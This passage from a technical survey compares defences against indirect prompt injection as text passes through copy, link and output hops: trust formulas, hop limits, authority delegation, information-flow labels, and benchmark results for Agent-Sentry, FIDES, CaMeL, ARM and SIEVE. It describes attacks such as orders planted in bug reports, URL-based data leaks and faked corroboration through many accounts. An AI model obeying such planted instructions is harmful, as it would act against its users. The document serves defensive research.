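Long chains of honest parties can also get unreasonably low scores. If 32 careful parties each score 0.95, the product is 0.19, slightly below the 0.2 given to a stranger who writes to the agent directly. That may be a fair estimate of how garbled the message has become, but it is a poor estimate of whether someone is attacking the agent. An attacker who can reach the agent in one step, as in GitLost, also avoids the penalty for chain length.

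The two formulas seem to suit different kinds of unreliability. Raja separates a party's integrity (whether someone can make it lie) from its precision (how often it makes honest mistakes). The minimum suits integrity because a single hostile author is enough to make a message dangerous, while some form of multiplication suits precision because small losses add up. Software could keep a separate score for each.

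Either way, someone has to supply the numbers. Raja prefers grades such as "reliable" and "weak", because uncalibrated decimals invite misplaced confidence. A system that uses grades can take the lowest one but cannot multiply them.

### A fixed number of hops

A hop limit is easy to build because it needs no scores. Kao and colleagues' advice to follow at most one link is a limit of this kind, and Agent-Sentry treats an untrusted hop depth of 2 or more as a warning sign. But a hop count doesn't reflect who the parties are. In the table, a limit of two hops accepts the stranger's message and rejects the one from ten careful parties, when it should do the opposite. A limit of one would reject both, but the stranger could then write to the agent directly.

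The result also depends on where counting starts and which sources count as untrusted, as the bicycle shop example showed. A company that sets a limit of one might therefore believe it has excluded text that its software admits with a count of zero untrusted hops.

Internet routers use a similar counter. Each router that forwards a packet reduces the count by one and discards the packet if the count reaches zero. This stops packets from circulating forever, but no one takes the count as evidence that the sender is honest. A hop limit for agents similarly restricts how much material someone has to check, and it could stop an injection from spreading through a long series of agents.

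### Corroboration as an exception

Raja's framework keeps the minimum but adds a way to raise the result. It borrows from the classical Islamic study of hadith, reports about the words and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars attached to each report its isnād, the chain of people who had passed it on, and graded those people in a discipline called rijāl. Raja's framework treats sources, extraction programs, models and human contributors as the narrators. It grades each one as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected separately for each subject, since a model may be accurate about history and poor at physics.

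A chain gets the grade of its lowest-graded narrator. If the record of the chain has a gap, the claim is graded weak at best, however good the known narrators are. Raja compares this with the American rule on hearsay within hearsay, under which each link in a chain of testimony must qualify separately.

Independent chains that support the same claim can then raise its grade. Raja caps how high the grade can rise and requires at least one of the supporting chains to meet a minimum standard by itself, so weak sources cannot raise a claim's grade just by agreeing with one another. The framework also checks the content separately, and a person reviews any claim from a well-graded chain that contradicts what the system already holds.

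Raja also distinguishes steps that can only lose information, such as cutting a document into pieces, from steps in which a model writes new text. A model might use its general knowledge to correct an earlier mistake, or replace a correct statement with a wrong one. Raja therefore lets a model raise a claim's grade only up to the model's own grade, and only when other chains support the correction.

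Corroboration reduces errors when chains fail independently. If two such chains are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If both got the claim from the same source, and that source is wrong 10% of the time, their agreement does not reduce that error rate. Raja's program looks for shared narrators, related models and common upstream sources, but Raja notes that it would miss two apparently separate sources repeating a mistake they both received.

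An attacker can also fake independence, as 0DIN's researchers did with their matching setup notes and error message. Radware suspects that one person was behind the 74 accounts in the GitHub campaign. The exception therefore gives attackers a way to gain trust that the plain minimum does not. It may also be of limited use, since Raja's prototype could approve at most 4.8% of claims in its main test, largely because its content checker could not judge ordinary prose.

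Even perfect corroboration can only show that a claim is true. If three customers independently ask the bicycle shop to ship their orders first, the shop can be more certain that they want this, but they still have no authority to decide which orders ship first.

### Authority follows a different rule

A bug report might describe a real crash, with steps any developer can repeat. If an agent repeats them and sees the crash, it should believe the report almost completely. But if the report also tells the agent to upload the project's passwords, reproducing the crash doesn't give the report's author the authority to order that.

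An agent needs one measure of whether to believe a text and a separate record of the text's authority, because a single trust score cannot represent both. Suppose a bug report describes a crash and also contains an order, and the agent acts on any text with a score of at least 0.8. Confirming the crash would raise the report's score past 0.8, and the agent would also follow the order. A lower score would block the order but could also lead the agent to ignore a real bug. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, uses labels that separate authority from belief. A "trusted" value is one that someone has authorised for use, whether or not it is factually correct.

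Authority starts with someone who has it, and reaches others only by delegation. Nobody can delegate more than they hold. If A₀ is the set of actions a user may take, and C₁ to Cₙ are the sets permitted by each successive delegation, the last agent in the chain has:

Aₙ = A₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The intersection (∩) contains only the actions that appear in every set, so each delegation can narrow the authority but never widen it. A copy hop delegates no authority, so when the help desk turns an email into a ticket, the customer's words gain none of the help desk's rights.

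In the bicycle shop, an employee might be allowed to read tickets, look up orders and write to customers. The employee asks an agent only to look up the order in one ticket. If that agent delegates to a second agent, it can pass on only the right to look up that order. The page the customer linked to never has any authority, even if the agent treats its contents as true and three company systems have relayed it.

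Capability tokens can enforce the narrowing. Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. A service creates the first tag from a secret key, and each holder can add a condition by computing a new tag from the old one:

tag₀ = H(secret key, token's identifier)

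tagᵢ = H(tagᵢ₋₁, condition i)

A holder who wants to delegate adds a condition such as "only order 41" or "only until noon" and passes on the new tag. The recipient can add more conditions but cannot remove one, because that would require recovering an earlier tag. The service uses its secret key to recompute the whole series of tags and then checks every condition. Chinaei draws on the same idea in ARM, where each session has a token that the agent cannot change and that lists the permitted tools and limits on their use.

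In Costello's attack on ServiceNow, the second agent ran with all of the administrator's rights. If the original request had created a token only for reading and categorising tickets, that agent would have had no right to edit records, which could have stopped the attack.

This works only if the recipient acts under the authority that came with the request. The bicycle shop's dispatch colleague can already reorder the queue, so a misleading message could persuade them to do it. A token also does little to control the content of a permitted action. An agent allowed to message dispatch can repeat the customer's claim as fact. Limits on authority reduce what a misled agent can do, but whoever reads its messages still needs to know where the content came from.

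### The developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should treat instructions from different sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its own root rules, system messages, developers, users and default guidelines from highest to lowest authority. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority delegates it to them.

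Giving no authority to the model's own messages matters for output hops. An agent that has copied a stranger's request into its notes should not obey that request later just because it now appears in the agent's own words.

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the 2025 version and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk, whereas the 2025 version mentioned hidden instructions on websites only as one way a model might end up with the wrong goal. The new version also prohibits models from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which is close to the rule that authority can only narrow.

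The update also explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This guidance is useful for ordinary requests but could create a way around the ranking. If a model inferred the user's wishes from a summary containing a false approval, like those in Dabirsiaghi's experiments, it could follow a stranger's instructions as if they were the user's. Because "the user approved this" is a claim about authority, an agent should look for the approval in a reliable record instead of estimating how likely the claim is to be true.

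Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets the same default for documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should consider them when deciding how to help the user, but should not obey them directly. A coordinating agent should also treat the work that a subordinate agent returns as information. If an agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and check it when the consequences are serious.

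The two companies differ mainly in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. OpenAI's ranking makes it easier to determine in advance which instruction should take priority. Anthropic's approach leaves more to Claude's judgment, which may help in cases that no rule covers but is harder to check. Both approaches should lead to the same decision about a command hidden in a web page.

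Neither document needs a rule that reduces trust with each hop, because instructions in a tool output have no authority from the first hop. The danger is that a hop can move the text to a place where it gains authority. Under the 2025 Model Spec, ordinary text in a user or developer message can count as an instruction, and developers may also put data in user messages. OpenAI's Codex issue labeler inserted issues written by strangers directly into the prompt. Read literally, the Spec's ranking of authority would have given those issues the authority of whoever wrote the prompt, unless the workflow marked them as quoted or untrusted.

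These rules also describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A written rule can specify what the model should do, but the surrounding software still has to stop the model when it does something else.

### Labels that drag everything down

A common objection to the minimum is that nearly everything soon becomes untrusted. If an action draws on ten inputs, and each has an independent 10% chance of coming from an outsider, only 35% of actions (0.9¹⁰) keep a trusted label. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, the label applies to the whole program, so a help desk agent that read one customer's email could not change anything above that customer's trust level for the rest of the session.

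Labelling individual values reduces the problem. In ARM, a contact record can have a trusted name and an untrusted email address. An agent can then use the name in a greeting, but ARM blocks a message to that address. However, someone has to decide how to label each field. Otherwise, every field takes the label of the whole record.

Language models also make it hard to know which values influenced an action. A model processes everything in its context together, so an email from an hour ago could affect the wording of a message that contains none of the email's text. ARM counts only the inputs recorded for each call, so it can miss this influence. Counting everything the model had read would catch it but bring back the original problem.

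PerMIT avoids this choice by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory. The main model receives only opaque references to what it finds, such as "item 7", and can pass them around without reading the text they refer to. As a result, the main model cannot respond to something in an email until someone has approved the relevant text.

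### Tasks that depend on following a document

Jiang and colleagues note that some legitimate tasks require an agent to follow instructions in a document, and others depend on untrusted memory. The Model Spec allows for such tasks through delegation.

The difficulty is deciding how much authority to delegate. If the software sets the limits before the agent opens the document, an attacker's text cannot widen them. But the user has usually not read the document either, and may leave out a step it legitimately requires. If the agent sets the limits after reading the document, it can allow for every necessary step, but an attacker's text can then influence the limits.

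A compromise is for the agent to start with narrow permissions and ask the user whenever the document requires more. The installation might begin with permission to download packages from the usual registry, and the agent would ask before using any other server. The user sees each added permission, but the requests are interruptions, and people choose modes such as Cursor's auto-run to avoid them.

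By the narrowing rule, a README can give a linked page no more authority than the README itself has, and it can give none if the user did not allow further delegation. Few users will have considered whether to allow it. A cautious default is for the agent to use linked pages as information but not follow instructions in them, although this would break some of the same legitimate projects as a ban on links.

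### Raising a label after a check

If labels can only fall, an agent can never use an outsider's bank details to pay a genuine invoice. Someone must be able to check a value and raise its label, which security researchers call endorsement. Chinaei leaves endorsement as an open problem and suggests recorded approvals for particular values or transformations.

PerMIT, which appeared six months later, does something similar. Before the main model can use an untrusted value in a sensitive action, a confirmation gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person, a model or both then approve or reject the value. An approved value becomes trusted for that tool.

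Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the core of both proofs by computer. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or the gate approved, character for character, for that tool. Second, untrusted text can influence the main model only through what the gate displays and the decisions made there. If two runs have the same user input, random choices, gate displays and gate decisions, the main model behaves identically in both, even if the hidden text differs. An attacker therefore has to get something harmful past the gate.

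The approval does not record the task, the purpose, the date or the other values used with it, though a user might assume it does. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner approves a supplier's account number for one payment and an amount of $900 for another. The first guarantee would not rule out a later payment of $900 to that supplier, even though the owner never approved that combination. Macaroon-style conditions could limit an approval to one order or one day, but the owner would then have to approve more payments and might start doing so without checking them.

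The guarantee also assumes that whoever approves a value means to authorise it. In Kao and colleagues' study, all the reviewers missed the instructions planted in READMEs, although nobody had asked them to look for any. An account number is much shorter than a README, but the owner still has to know whose account it is. The gate can show that the number came from an email, but not that the supplier sent it.

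Researchers disagree about automated checking. Chinaei argues that whatever raises a label must be outside the language model's reach and resistant to manipulation. Jiang and colleagues allow a language model to do the checking. This would save the user a lot of work, and judging one value against one instruction is easier than reading a whole web page as an agent. But the attacker may have written the value, and several of Hu's monitors approved most risky actions despite an "unverified" mark. Using a second model therefore doesn't by itself make the check reliable.

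PerMIT can also pool approvals. A shared item becomes "community-confirmed" for a given tool when enough users have approved it for that tool, and later users can then skip the check. Each identity counts only once per item. If someone rejects an item, its promotion stops and a panel of later users decides whether to keep it. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the risk of promoting a poisoned item falls as the community grows.

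One of those assumptions is that an attacker controls only a limited number of identities. This is the independence problem again, because 74 accounts with respectable histories would count as 74 users even if one person ran them all. Pooled approval also works poorly for decisions that depend on the individual user. Thousands of people can reasonably confirm the address of a public software registry, but they can't know whether this shop owes this supplier $900.

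## Tests of defences that track sources or limit hops

A trust rule protects an agent only if software applies it, and that software can fail by letting an injection through or by stopping legitimate work. Most tests of such software use one of two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant for banking, travel, Slack and office work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) added longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life that the agent cannot fully plan in advance. Both benchmarks place the injection directly in material the agent reads, so neither reproduces a hop in which the injection is copied from one place to another, such as from an email to a ticket.

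### How Agent-Sentry decides

Agent-Sentry, the defence that introduced untrusted hop depth, records each run. For every argument in a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, the agent reports which earlier steps supplied the value and whether it copied, derived or generated it. Sequeira and Iqbal collect these reports by adding instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to the tools, and they remove the fields before a tool runs. The reports form a graph that traces each value back to the user's request or to something the agent retrieved.

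Before the agent sends a message, makes a payment or takes another action, the software applies up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the graph with graphs from earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. It uses features such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources, and does not interpret the retrieved text.
2. If the action is ambiguous, the software looks up its sensitive values in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are familiar and came from trusted sources.
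3. A language model judges whatever remains. It compares the action with the user's request and with short excerpts of the untrusted text that supplied the values.

In one example, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection makes the agent email a colleague as well. Other users have good reason to email this colleague, so a list of approved addresses would have to either allow the injected email or block the legitimate ones. Agent-Sentry records that the address came from an untrusted retrieval, so its first two checks classify the action as ambiguous. The judge then blocks the email because the user's request didn't mention one.

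Only the first check, which has two versions, uses hop depth. One version is a machine learning model with 17 features, including the greatest hop depth among the action's arguments. The other combines 11 hand-written detectors into rules. One of these detectors warns when a value has passed through more untrusted retrievals than any value in the recorded legitimate runs.

Agent-Sentry has no fixed limit of two hops, even though Sequeira and Iqbal call a depth of 2 the signature of a laundered injection. If an agent's normal work often reaches a depth of 3, that depth alone triggers no warning. A depth warning also cannot block an action on its own, because every rule combines at least two detectors. Sequeira and Iqbal did not test the system without hop depth, so how much hop depth contributes to the results is unknown.

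### Agent-Sentry's results

Sequeira and Iqbal recorded undefended agents on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, then replayed 670 of the runs through Agent-Sentry. An injection had succeeded in 544 of these runs, and the other 126 were legitimate. Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the successful injections. It allowed 95.1% of the legitimate runs according to the paper's abstract and 95.4% according to the introduction, while the rates for the seven individual agents average 96.2%. The paper does not explain the differences.

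These small discrepancies matter less than the fact that the rules had learned from the same runs. Sequeira and Iqbal defend this set-up as a fair comparison with defences whose authors write policies with the whole benchmark in view. For an estimate of performance on new runs, their other tests are more useful:

| What the first check learned from | Version | Injections blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
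|---|---|---|---|
| The runs in the test | Rules | 94.3% | 95.1% or 95.4% |
| Other runs from the same benchmarks | Rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Mostly other runs from the same benchmarks | Machine learning | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| A separate set of generated tasks | Rules | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| A separate set of generated tasks | Machine learning | 90.9% | 64.4% |

On new runs, the system blocks nearly the same share of injections but stops more legitimate work. This is partly because users in these benchmarks often leave every sensitive detail to the agent, for example by asking it to pay the bill in a file. A legitimate account number then comes from the same kind of source as an attacker's. In the separate set of generated tasks, users more often supplied at least one sensitive value themselves. When Sequeira and Iqbal trained and tested the machine learning version on different parts of that set,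 it blocked 96.8% of injections and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs.

Ticket work resembles the harder case because an employee who asks an agent to handle a ticket usually leaves the details in the ticket. Agent-Sentry, using rules learned from other runs of the same benchmarks, allowed 76.9% of legitimate GitHub runs, a lower share than in any other setting except shopping.

The source record added little accuracy beyond what the judge could achieve alone. Given a carefully tuned prompt and the agent's source reports, the judge alone blocked 95.4% of injections and allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs on the generated tasks. With an untuned prompt, these rates fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. The first two checks make the system much faster and less dependent on the judge's prompt. In the machine learning version, only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge, which cut the average delay from 2.4 seconds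 to 0.07 seconds. The rules version sent 31% of decisions to the judge, so its results depend more on a language model.

### What Agent-Sentry's record leaves out

The agent supplies much of the record itself. Sequeira and Iqbal say that their checks on its reports reduce but don't eliminate reliance on the agent, and they suggest using a separate model to track sources.

As the bicycle shop example showed, the record also misses copies made before the run, and a value taken directly from a tracker labelled as trusted has a hop depth of 0.

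Sequeira and Iqbal define a tool as untrusted if outsiders can influence its data, so a tracker that receives customer emails should not be labelled trusted. However, whoever assigns the label has to know that the tracker receives those emails. The label also applies to the whole tool, so employees' and customers' tickets get the same one.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives each piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label, combines labels using a lattice like Denning's, and enforces fixed policies based on them. Under a strict policy, an agent that has read anything untrusted can no longer take consequential actions, so reading a single email could prevent it from doing further useful work.

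FIDES hides untrusted values from the planning model and gives it a name for each one. Suppose a user asks an agent to look through three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model receives a name for each email's contents. It queries a second model, which has no tools, about whether there is a request, and can restrict the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details into another hidden value, which the planning model passes to the calendar without seeing it. The emails can then influence whether the agent creates an event and what the event contains, but they cannot give the planning model new instructions. The version that Costa and colleagues tested did not restrict the second model's answers, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

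With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a genuine success. The cost in completed tasks, measured without attacks, was large:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
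|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES lost the most tasks in banking and Slack. In more than 40% of the tasks there, the agent has to read data before it can decide what to do, compared with 10% or fewer in the other two settings. Some of the losses were intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent.

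Other losses came from GPT-4o's mistakes with hidden values. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the losses could be smaller with current ones.

The perfect protection also depends on accurate labels. AgentDojo does not supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections used it. The test measures how well the policies work when someone already knows where attackers can write, and a company has no list of those places for its own systems. Costa and colleagues give a search of a corporate database as an example of a trusted retrieval, but such a database could easily contain a ticket copied from an outsider's email.

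### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside material. One model turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside material. This suits tasks whose steps can be planned in advance, such as paying a particular bill, which requires reading one file and making one payment. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through.

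CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 52% to 60% of the tasks, and Llama 3.3 completed 10%. CaMeL also reduced the attack success rate from between 12% and 38% to zero, but this is weak evidence of protection because an agent that cannot complete its assigned task has little opportunity to follow an attacker's instructions.

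Sequeira and Iqbal ran CaMeL themselves with GPT-4o-mini and also found that it completed no AgentDyn tasks. On AgentDojo, it completed 65% of Slack tasks, 53% of office tasks, 50% of banking tasks and 6% of travel tasks. Across both benchmarks, it blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark paper, omits CaMeL from its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL "requires extensive suite-specific policies". More policy work might help with some tasks, but Li and colleagues attribute the zero to CaMeL's fixed program, which cannot include a step the agent learns about only later.

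Agents that follow links or documentation often need to act on third-party instructions. Every AgentDyn task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. Installing software from a README also depends on such instructions, so a plan that excludes them all prevents the installation as well as harmful detours.

DRIFT, another defence that Li and colleagues tested, starts with a plan but can approve departures from it. With the three commercial models, it completed 30% to 37% of tasks, and 0.8% to 3.1% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues told all the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so these results do not show how well a defence would work if it could ask.

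The figures for Agent-Sentry, FIDES and CaMeL cannot be used to rank them. Agent-Sentry's 87.1% is the share of already successful runs that it would have allowed to continue. FIDES completed 50.0% of all tasks, including in that total tasks that the undefended agent also failed. This is about 59% of the undefended agent's 84.3% completion rate, but FIDES was tested with a different model and different tasks from Agent-Sentry.

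### ARM and SIEVE

Chinaei tested ARM, the monitor that applies the minimum rule, on only three scenarios: the reformatted payment request, the email about a protected file, and a contact record with both trusted and untrusted fields. The tests compared two versions of the software that differed only in how they tracked sources. The simpler version checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, and it missed all three attacks. ARM blocked all three, and each decision took less than a millisecond.

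Chinaei designed each scenario so that one of ARM's features would decide the outcome. The test confirms that those features work as intended, but three hand-picked attacks cannot establish a success rate. Chinaei did not measure how often ARM blocks legitimate actions, such as a harmless call that follows a refusal, and leaves tests on standard benchmarks and on multi-agent systems to future work.

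*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an output hop. Its defence uses the user's request to build a graph of the expected tool calls and the expected source of each value. It allows actions that match the graph and scores all others to decide whether to approve them, block them or ask the user. A language model's assessment of whether the task needs the action makes up 70% of the score, and the reliability of the source makes up only 10%.

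Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark with eight types of attack, of which handoff injection is the closest to an output hop. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 5.94% of attacks succeeded across all eight types, and the agent completed 97.5% of tasks when there was no attack. The success rate for handoff injection alone may differ. On AgentDojo, with DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 0.34% and 87.63%. A simulated user with relevant knowledge of each task answered SIEVE's questions, and real users might answer them less carefully.

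### Limits on links in products

Some companies now restrict which links their agents may open. Willison (2026) described a change to Claude's web fetch tool on 15 July. In Claude's chat product, the tool could open an address only if the user had entered it or Claude's search tool had returned it. This prevents an injected instruction from making Claude send private information to a stranger's server by putting it in a new web address.

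Anthropic had also let the tool open links in pages it had already fetched. Researcher Ayush Paul showed that a malicious website could use this permission to learn a user's name, home city and employer. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it removed the permission to fix it.

The new rule sets a hop limit of zero for links found inside a fetched page. If a user gives Claude the first page of a manual, Claude can read that page but cannot follow its links to the next one. The user has to paste in each address, or Claude has to find the page through a search. The rule also makes it harder to check an article's sources or follow installation instructions across several pages. Willison does not estimate how many tasks this affects.

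OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) concerns the same kind of leak. A web address can carry private data, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. According to a summary on the website Gend, OpenAI's agent opens a link automatically only if the exact address is already in an independent index of the public web. For other addresses, the user may see a warning that the link is unverified and could include information from the conversation, and can then decide whether to continue.

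In a post about designing agents to resist prompt injection, OpenAI describes a protection that checks whether a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another approach. The protection also covers navigation in the Atlas browser and in Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for longer investigations.

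Anthropic's rule would stop the agent from opening the customer's page from the bicycle shop's ticket, because the employee had not entered the address and no search had returned it. OpenAI's rule would let the agent open the page if it was already in the public index. Otherwise, the agent might ask the employee.

OpenAI's rule keeps more of the web useful, since an agent can follow a long series of public pages. However, the rule protects against leaks, and Gend notes that it does not establish whether a page is trustworthy. The agent could still read the customer's claim of priority and repeat it to dispatch.

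A warning also protects users only if they heed it. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous permission request during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked 89% of these requests. Link warnings may be rare enough that people read them more carefully, but the study is a reason not to count a warning as a block.

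OpenAI has offered a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, since June 2026. It limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but users lose some features. OpenAI states that the mode does not keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, so a misled agent could still give its user a false answer.

### Which hops the tests covered

In an evaluation of indirect injection that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation. The result is an overall rate and does not show how protection changes with each hop.

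Most tests of source tracking have the same problem, because AgentDojo and AgentDyn report results by setting or task, not by the route the text took. In Dabirsiaghi's work on summaries, which gives the clearest result for a handoff, tools that kept each message's role never attributed an outsider's words to the user. ARM's result for output hops comes from one scenario, in which it stopped a message the finance department might have trusted.

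In the table, "untested" means that none of these tests measured the defence against that kind of hop separately.

| Defence | Copy hop | Link hop | Output hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | Untested; its record starts after the copy | Untested; it counts successive retrievals within a run | Untested; its record ends with the run |
| FIDES | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| CaMeL | Untested | Untested; it completed no AgentDyn tasks | Untested |
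| ARM | Untested | Untested | Blocked the attack in one scenario |
| SIEVE | Untested | Untested | Untested separately; handoffs are part of the 5.94% overall rate |
| Keeping message roles in summaries | Untested | Not designed for this | No false attributions in 60 summaries |
| Anthropic's fetch rule | Not designed for this | Prevents the hop for links in fetched pages; effect on injection rates untested | Not designed for this |
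| OpenAI's public-address rule | Not designed for this | Restricts automatic opening to public addresses; effect on injection rates untested | Not designed for this |
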